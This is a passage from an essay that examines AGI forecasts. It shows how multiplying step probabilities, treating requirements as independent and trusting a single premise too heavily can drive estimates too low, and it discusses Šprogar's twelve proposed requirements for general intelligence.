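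|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for it | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| They build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| They greatly expand production of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
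| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. The judges of the contest the paper was written for had put the probability of AGI by 2043, on much the same definition, between about 10 and 45 percent.

Writing the steps out is useful because it gives critics much more to examine than a single figure such as "30 percent." Readers who think 0.4 percent is too low can say which row they reject, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite them to put in their own numbers. A list also makes it harder to overlook partial success, such as a machine that can do everything but costs too much to use.

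However, they themselves point out that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the result will be too low if one overlooks other routes to the same goal, or forgets that success at the earlier steps should change our view of the later ones.

A simpler list shows how much these mistakes matter. Suppose ten requirements each have a 60 percent chance of being met, independently of one another. The chance of meeting them all is

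0.6^10 ≈ 0.6 percent.

Now suppose that each has a 30 percent chance of not being a requirement after all, because some other route avoids it. It then stands in the way only 70 percent of the time, so the chance of getting past it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the chance of getting past all ten is

0.72^10 ≈ 3.7 percent.

That is six times higher, although no one has become more optimistic about meeting any of the requirements.

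The requirements may also have a common cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each requirement has a 90 percent chance of being met if it goes well and a 30 percent chance if it goes badly. Each still has a 60 percent chance overall. But someone who sees the first requirement met should raise their estimate for the second to 75 percent, and after seeing two met, they should raise their estimate for the third to 84 percent. Before any are met, the chance of meeting all ten is about 17 percent.

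| | All ten are really required | Each has a 30% chance of not being required |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Common cause | 17% | 24% |

All four answers come from ten requirements with a 60 percent chance each. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver made an estimate like the one in the top left corner. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One unlikely outcome doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has survived five such stages probably has a better than even chance at the sixth.

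Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making either mistake. They adjusted their estimates for earlier successes, sometimes downwards. They assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. This is a fair answer on the second mistake, though readers still have to trust that the adjustments were big enough.

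Their answer is weaker on other routes. They say the steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. But learning faster than people is necessary only if time is short. A machine that took ten years to learn surgery would have to do so only once, because its makers could copy it.

The row with the lowest probability, 16 percent, depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP a second, and think it 80 percent likely that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was probably enough, which is just below their range. A leading AI chip could already do about that much in 2023 and cost a few dollars an hour to rent. If Carlsmith is right and the software exists, the row should be close to 100 percent. That would raise the result from 0.4 to 2.5 percent, and the requirement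 for chip production would also be easier to meet.

The definition matters even more. If it requires only a machine that can do people's cognitive work, at any price and on any scale, the rows on cost, robots and production no longer apply, and the probabilities in the remaining seven multiply to about 9 percent.

Lists of missing abilities have the same problem as lists of steps. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. A method that generalized much better would probably also need less data and make fewer mistakes, so it would be wrong to treat these as six separate obstacles.

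### Less than one in a thousand

An argument that starts from a single requirement can also lead to a very low probability. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1 percent.

1. General intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data.
2. Present AI systems learn extremely slowly. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for 60,000 years of game time, while even a generous estimate gives a human professional 23 years, so people learn it more than 2,500 times faster.
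3. Scaling won't fix this, because there isn't enough electricity or data, AI can't learn from video as it learns from text, and present systems adapt and generalize badly.
4. So AGI by 2032 is almost impossible.

To see how sure of the premise someone has to be, suppose the conclusion is certain if the premise is true. If it is false, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2032. Then

chance of AGI by 2032 = (1 − probability of the premise) × 0.10.

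The result can be below 0.1 percent only if the premise is more than 99 percent certain. Hardly any claim about what human-level AI requires deserves that much confidence, unless it is true by definition.

If this premise means that the finished system must pick up new work about as fast as people do, 95 percent confidence or more seems reasonable. But the figures for AlphaStar are about a different kind of data efficiency, training a system on little data. That is at most a requirement for builders who can't get more data, so the claim that every human-level AI must be trained this way deserves much less confidence, certainly under 50 percent.

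On the more plausible reading, the argument also has to establish that nobody will build a fast learner by 2032. The evidence for that never justified anything close to 99 percent confidence, and it has since weakened. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any field. The following year, OpenAI reported a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most human testers. Neither result means that AGI will arrive by 2032, but 99.9 percent confidence should rest on evidence that is harder to weaken.

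The electricity argument relies on a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, which implies that repeating the scale-up developers have already made in one kind of training would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That is a strong reason to doubt this route, but it doesn't limit methods that need less computation. Bouchard also admits to having given no real thought to how to calculate what AGI needs.

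Bouchard also writes of learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved". That is reasonable, but not knowing when a problem will be solved justifies such a low probability no better than it justified Benson-Tilsen's 1 percent. Even if the solution were equally likely to come in any of the next thousand years, the chance of it coming in the next seven would be 0.7 percent. The probability could be lower if several problems had to be solved. If there were three, each equally likely to be solved in any year of the next century, the chance of solving all of them within seven years would be 0.07^3, or about 0.03 percent. But this again treats the problems as independent.

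In the comments, the employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argues that Bouchard should become less confident on learning that experts gave a rapid scenario 23 percent. The employee is also a sceptic, who gave it perhaps 2 or 3 percent. Bouchard answers that it makes sense to see the survey before changing any numbers, and also distrusts forecasters who don't seem to know the arguments against them. Both are legitimate reasons to discount other people's views, but they don't justify ignoring them. If there is even a 5 percent chance that 23 percent is about right, the estimate should be

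0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 23 ≈ 1.2 percent.

Bouchard points out that AI experts and experienced forecasters give a median date for AGI after 2045, which seems to make the forecast less of an outlier. But we can infer little about the early years from a median alone. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year until it arrives, and the median is 2045, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2032 is about one in five.

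### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Bouchard's forecast at least has a date, so events can count against it. "Human-level AI needs to learn on the job" has no date or other condition that would show it had failed. To make such a claim testable, its author has to state the route it covers, the limits on resources, the level of performance, and the observation that would refute it. The table states these for an invented claim from each side.

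| | Something is missing | Nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | AI must keep learning on the job | More computing power is enough |
| Route | Language models whose networks stay fixed after training | Language models built and trained like the best ones of 2026 |
| Resources | No more than a bookkeeper's salary to run | 1,000 times as much training compute |
| Performance | Six months as a company's bookkeeper, with no more mistakes than a typical one | The same |
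| Refuted by | One such model that succeeds | A model trained with that much compute that fails |

Each version covers much less than the original claim, since some other machine might manage the bookkeeping even if no fixed network ever does. But we can find out whether the narrower claim is wrong, and its author can reasonably be much more confident in it than in a claim about every possible machine.

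The claim on the left is easier to refute than the claim on the right. Anyone who builds a successful AI bookkeeper refutes it, perhaps by accident, whereas refuting the claim on the right requires someone to pay for an enormous training run. Until someone does, supporters of that claim can say that nobody has tried, so they should also predict what smaller increases in compute will achieve.

Before choosing a percentage, people can use an exercise that Kahneman and Klein recommend to teams with a plan. Everyone imagines that the plan has already failed and takes two minutes to write down why. People find more faults when they treat a failure as certain. For a claim that human-level AI requires something, they would imagine that somebody has built one without it and write down how it works. This won't reveal designs that nobody can conceive of, but it may bring out some that people had half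 thought of and dismissed.

Researchers who make many small claims of this kind also start to get the feedback they need to improve their intuition. After fifty claims, others can see how often the ones made with 90 percent confidence came true. That record might not carry over to human-level AI, since it would cover only narrow claims, but most people in the debate now have no record.

### Twelve requirements and their tests

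*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) is an unusually precise attempt to state what AGI needs. It proposes twelve requirements for any system with human-level general intelligence and provides a public program with a test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-digit binary signals, whose meaning it doesn't know, and has to predict the next one. To test generalization, for example, the program shows it patterns that move one place to the right at each step, then a new pattern, 0001001000. The system has to predict 0000100100.

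Other requirements are that the system starts with no knowledge of its environment, that it never behaves randomly, that every input leaves a permanent trace, and that each update finishes within a fixed time. Unlike most claims about what human-level AI requires, these are defined exactly enough that a critic can see what each one excludes.

A system that has general intelligence but lacks one of Šprogar's twelve requirements would refute his claim that they are necessary. He names the wrong test when he writes that finding a system that meets all twelve and isn't intelligent would refute his hypothesis. Such a system would refute the claim that the requirements are sufficient, and he says he doesn't make that claim.

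He has already built a program that passes all twelve tests, though he doesn't consider it intelligent. He concludes, reasonably, that a designer who knows the tests can build a system that passes them without meeting the requirements behind them. So the tests can detect some systems that lack the twelve features, but they provide no evidence that general intelligence needs those features.

We can look for such evidence by checking whether people meet the requirements. Šprogar says nobody can verify this, because it would mean inspecting and comparing the states of people's brains. But people fail at least one requirement if we take it literally. They can't keep a permanent trace of every input, because a human brain is finite and, as he acknowledges, no system with a fixed amount of memory can do this. He answers that brains meet an approximate version, but then the approximate version is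 the most that could be necessary.

He takes a stranger requirement from the resting period of neurons. A neuron can't fire again immediately, so he requires that a system be able to learn a repeating sequence only if no digit is 1 twice in a row. A machine that could also learn that a light stays on for two steps would fail, even though it can do more than a machine that passes. The requirement looks like a fact about the brain's parts that nobody has connected to intelligence.

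The requirement to start without knowledge is the easiest to test. According to Šprogar, language models violate it because developers train them on vast amounts of data before anyone uses them. If a language model ever did the full range of human cognitive work, that would refute the claim that human-level AI has to start without knowledge.
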